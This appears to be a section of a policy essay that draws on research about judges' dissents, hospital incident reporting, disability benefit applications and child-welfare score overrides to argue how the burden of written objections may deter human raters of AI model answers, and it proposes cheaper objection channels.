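Appeal judges face a similar imbalance. In the US federal courts of appeals, three judges usually decide a case and one of them writes the majority's opinion. Another judge who agrees can join it, but one who wants to explain a disagreement has to write a dissent. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) argues that this effort, along with the annoyance a dissent causes colleagues, sometimes leads judges to go along with decisions they think are wrong.

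A study compared dissent rates in 12 regional courts, called circuits, from 1990 to 2006. A circuit with 10% more cases per judge had about 7% fewer dissents, after accounting for the number of judges and how far apart they were ideologically. Over roughly the same period, the average caseload rose from 155 to 205 cases per active judge, and the dissent rate fell from 3.4% to 2.4%.

Dissents also make work for other people. Majority opinions were about 1,400 words longer when a judge dissented, after adjustment for features such as whether the court reversed the earlier decision. Circuits with 10% more judges had about 6.5% more dissents. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to judges in large circuits sitting together less often, which gives them less to lose by irritating each other. The reward for dissenting is usually small. Later decisions in the same circuit never cited 72 of the 80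 dissents in their sample. The Supreme Court was more likely to take a case with a dissent, though, at 9.0% compared with 1.7%.

This evidence is suggestive because federal judges have life tenure and write for a living. If even they keep quiet to save effort, people with less secure jobs and less practice at writing should be easier to deter. But the study is observational, and its main result uses the number of cases a circuit decided to calculate both the caseload and the dissent rate. More easy appeals, on which nobody disagrees, would raise the caseload and lower the dissent rate even if no judge had suppressed a dissent. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their caseload figures don't account for how difficult the cases were.

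### What hospital staff say stops them reporting

Hospitals ask staff to fill in a report when something goes wrong or nearly does. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 110 articles on why staff do or don't file these reports, and counted 748 mentions of barriers.

| Barrier to reporting | Mentions |
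|---|---|
| Fear of adverse consequences | 161 |
| Workload and competing priorities | 50 |
| Little or no harm to the patient | 40 |
| Uncertainty about what counts as an incident | 31 |
| Time needed to complete a report | 29 |
| Complexity of the reporting process | 28 |
| Lack of feedback afterwards | 26 |
| Lack of anonymity or confidentiality | 22 |

Fear came up more often than workload, time and complexity combined, but that doesn't mean it prevents more reports. An article could contribute several mentions, and researchers may have asked about fear more often than about forms. Most of the studies used questionnaires, so the figures largely reflect what staff said about their own behaviour. Archer and colleagues also recorded 12 mentions of fear making no difference and 13 of it making people more likely to report.

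Nurses report the same worries in more recent surveys. Smit and Peddle (2025), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, reviewed 16 studies in which nurses said they feared discipline, demotion, financial penalties or job loss. In one study, 89 of the 123 nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it. In another, 84% of nurses said they would not hide errors out of self-interest, but respondents tend to overstate their good intentions in surveys like these.

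Staff also complain about the form itself. In a survey in *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77.4% of health workers had not filled in any incident reports in the past year, and 30.3% said that long, complex forms discouraged them. *Learning in radiation oncology* followed a department that introduced a new reporting system. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of staff who saw no barriers to reporting rose from 34% to 43%, and nearly every perceived barrier became less common. The exception was the complaint that reporting takes too long, which rose from 31% to 35%.

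A nurse filing a hospital report may have to report their own mistake, whereas a rater who objects to A's dose is reporting the AI's. Fear of blame may therefore be weaker for raters, at least if the developer welcomes bad news about its model. Overseers probably do share hospital staff's reluctance to fill in a form about something that did little harm, because their doubts often concern an answer that hasn't hurt anyone yet. A long form makes such doubts easy to dismiss as too minor to report.

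### Who gives up when applying gets harder

If the extra work discouraged only people with weak claims, it would be a useful filter. Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped that burdens on welfare applicants could work this way. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) tested the idea on American disability benefits, using the closure of local Social Security offices. Staff there help people apply but do not decide who is medically eligible. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. The timing of the closures appears to have been effectively random, so the comparison is good evidence of cause and effect.

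After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. Each affected postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 successful claims per quarter, so about four in five of the people who gave up would have qualified, compared with 55% of applicants in the comparison areas. The effect differed sharply by type of applicant.

| Outcome of the application | Fall in applications |
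|---|---|
| Never approved | 4.8% |
| Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at once, condition might improve | 17% |
| Approved at once, condition not expected to improve | 3.3% |

The people most likely to give up had valid claims that officials did not recognise at first. Among overseers, the closest equivalent is probably a rater who objects to flattery, because a reviewer may see nothing wrong until the rater explains the problem at length. Raters would mostly still object to an obvious overdose if the form were long, just as people with the most severe disabilities mostly still pursued their claims. A developer that tracked only the total number of objections might see a modest fall and not realise that it had lost a large share of the subtle ones.

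Applications also fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school, compared with 5% among college graduates. In their appendix, Deshpande and Li show why a burden can have the opposite effect from the one Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted. The time it takes to apply most burdens people whose time is valuable, who tend to need the benefit less, while the mental effort most burdens people who find such tasks hard, who may need it more. A written justification takes both time and mental effort, and the effort is greatest for raters who struggle to write or who work in a second language.

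Other studies have found that burdens can improve targeting. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia by Alatas and colleagues (2016), where making households apply for a welfare programme, instead of enrolling them automatically, screened out richer households more than poorer ones. In an American experiment by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, help applying for food assistance brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller payments. The effect seems to depend on the burden and on who is close to giving up, so a developer can't assume that a form will deter mainly careless raters.

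All these applicants stood to gain money, whereas a rater who objects usually doesn't, so even a small burden might deter the rater. But applying for disability benefits takes far more work than typing a sentence in a text box. The study is strong evidence that a burden can deter the wrong people, but we can't infer from it how many objections a one-minute explanation would deter.

### Child-welfare staff who overrode a faulty score

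The best evidence against strong deterrence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, whose child-welfare staff Green singled out as an exception. Hotline staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. The tool also marks some high-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close one of those without investigating.

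A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated them and compared staff decisions on correct and incorrect scores. Staff investigated 66% of all cases the tool had marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it should not have marked. They therefore overrode the tool in about a third of the marked cases, and more often when it was wrong, even though every such override needed a supervisor's approval.

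Staff were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The results supported their decisions. More than half of the investigated cases that had been scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest.

The data only weakly support the idea that the approval rule held staff back when scores were too high. Staff needed no approval to investigate a case with a low score, which fits that idea. But they also needed none to close a case whose score was too high if it was outside the top band, and they hardly corrected for the error in those cases. They may have been more worried about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

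De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that these experienced staff had done the job without a score and that they could look up the original records. Raters often have neither advantage. The study was also retrospective and had no comparison group that could override without approval, so the approval rule might still have prevented some justified overrides.

Needing a supervisor's approval is also a different barrier from having to write a reason, because the overseer can discuss a doubt aloud and share responsibility for the decision. That may reduce the fear of blame and make it easier to express a vague concern. The Allegheny evidence is therefore reassuring about requiring a second person's agreement, but it is less relevant to requiring only a written reason.

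### Raters who may not skip a task

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that contractors rating answers from Google's Gemini models could no longer skip prompts that called for expertise they lacked. New instructions told the contractors, who worked for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could still skip a task if the prompt or answer was missing, or if the content was harmful enough to require special consent.

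Although this policy came from one client at one contractor and concerned expertise rather than conscience, it shows how a written note can replace a refusal. The note is useful only if it stays with the rating and the developer's training process uses both. Otherwise, training gives a guess about a medical dose the same weight as a pharmacist's judgement.

A rule that lets raters skip an item only if they explain why would discourage lazy skipping, but it would also lead raters who are honestly unsure to answer at random. Suppose a rater who earns 20 cents a minute needs two minutes to explain that they can't judge a dosing table. Explaining costs them 40 cents of their time, while picking an answer at random takes a few seconds and earns the usual payment. Allowing each rater a few unexplained skips would avoid much of this problem.

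### Making objections cheaper

The obvious remedy is to require reasons for agreement too. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who had to explain every decision rejected more of the AI's bad advice without rejecting more of its good advice. The main drawback is the amount of writing. If raters had spent half a minute writing a reason for each of the 35,613 judgements in the study by Shi and colleagues, they would have needed about 297 hours. Asking for reasons on a random tenth would reduce that to about 30 hours, but the software would have to select those pairs before the rater chooses an answer.

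Requiring reasons from everyone makes screening harder in one respect. When only objectors have to write, an objection shows that someone cared enough to make the effort. If everyone has to write, reviewers lose that signal and must find the objections among many more routine explanations. This seems a reasonable trade, since the signal was never much use against saboteurs. Where there is time, the EDPS suggests instead having overseers record their own decision before they see the system's, which requires less writing.

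A platform could also accept one line immediately and ask for detail later, much as under the emergency rules for pilots. This would address a difficulty described in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*. Most of the 52 people in focus groups at one English health trust thought that incident reports needed so much detail that staff should complete them at once, but they recognised that this wasn't always possible after a serious incident, when patients and colleagues needed attention first.

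During the delay, an honest rater forgets details and a dishonest one has time to prepare an explanation. Automatic logs can preserve some of the forgotten details. The platform should also ask for more only when the reviewer can't see the problem, since a rater who expects a long form next week may decide not to object. For the dangerous dose, a short note such as "check the amount" is enough.

Drafting help would most benefit people who have a sound worry but struggle to express it. After the Social Security offices closed, the number of applicants with a representative rose by 26%, though from a very low base, which suggests that some people look for help elsewhere when they lose it. A colleague or a language model could turn a rater's rough notes into a clear objection. But the same help would let a careless rater produce a convincing objection, so it would be safer for the software to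 display short questions, such as which line caused the doubt and who might be harmed, and to keep the rater's original answers next to the polished version.

Confidential channels address the fear of blame. In *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, staff said the lack of anonymity discouraged openness, particularly about colleagues' behaviour. But a fully anonymous objection can't be compared with the rater's other labels, which are the best evidence for finding saboteurs. A separate safety team could keep the names and make that comparison without telling the rater's manager. This would preserve most of the screening, but raters would have to trust the team, and in a small group the manager may guess who complained from the subject alone.

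Developers could also promise not to penalise objections made in good faith. If the $12-an-hour rater believed this promise, the 50-cent risk would be gone, and they would object to the dose at 40% confidence instead of 90%, and to the flattery at 60% instead of never. The promise has to cover mistaken objections, because a rater who is only 40% sure will usually be wrong.

This protection makes penalties a weaker deterrent to careless work, since a rater can claim good faith after almost any deviation. A developer can reduce this problem by protecting only the objection itself. A rater could press "I object" and be wrong without losing pay, but could still lose a bonus if the log had no record of them opening the answers. Saboteurs would gain little from this protection as long as an objection only puts a pair of answers on hold.

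Even an objection that is easy and safe to make may seem pointless if nobody responds. In the Kuwait survey, 31.3% of health workers said that a lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting, slightly more than the share who blamed the forms. A midwife quoted in *Beyond the report* had often written recommendations in the space provided and could not remember ever getting a response. A developer could tell the rater that a pharmacist had checked A's dose and that the instruction had changed. Telling raters exactly which reasons persuaded the reviewer would help saboteurs write more persuasive explanations, so it is safer to tell raters what happened to the answer than how the reviewer judged their explanation.
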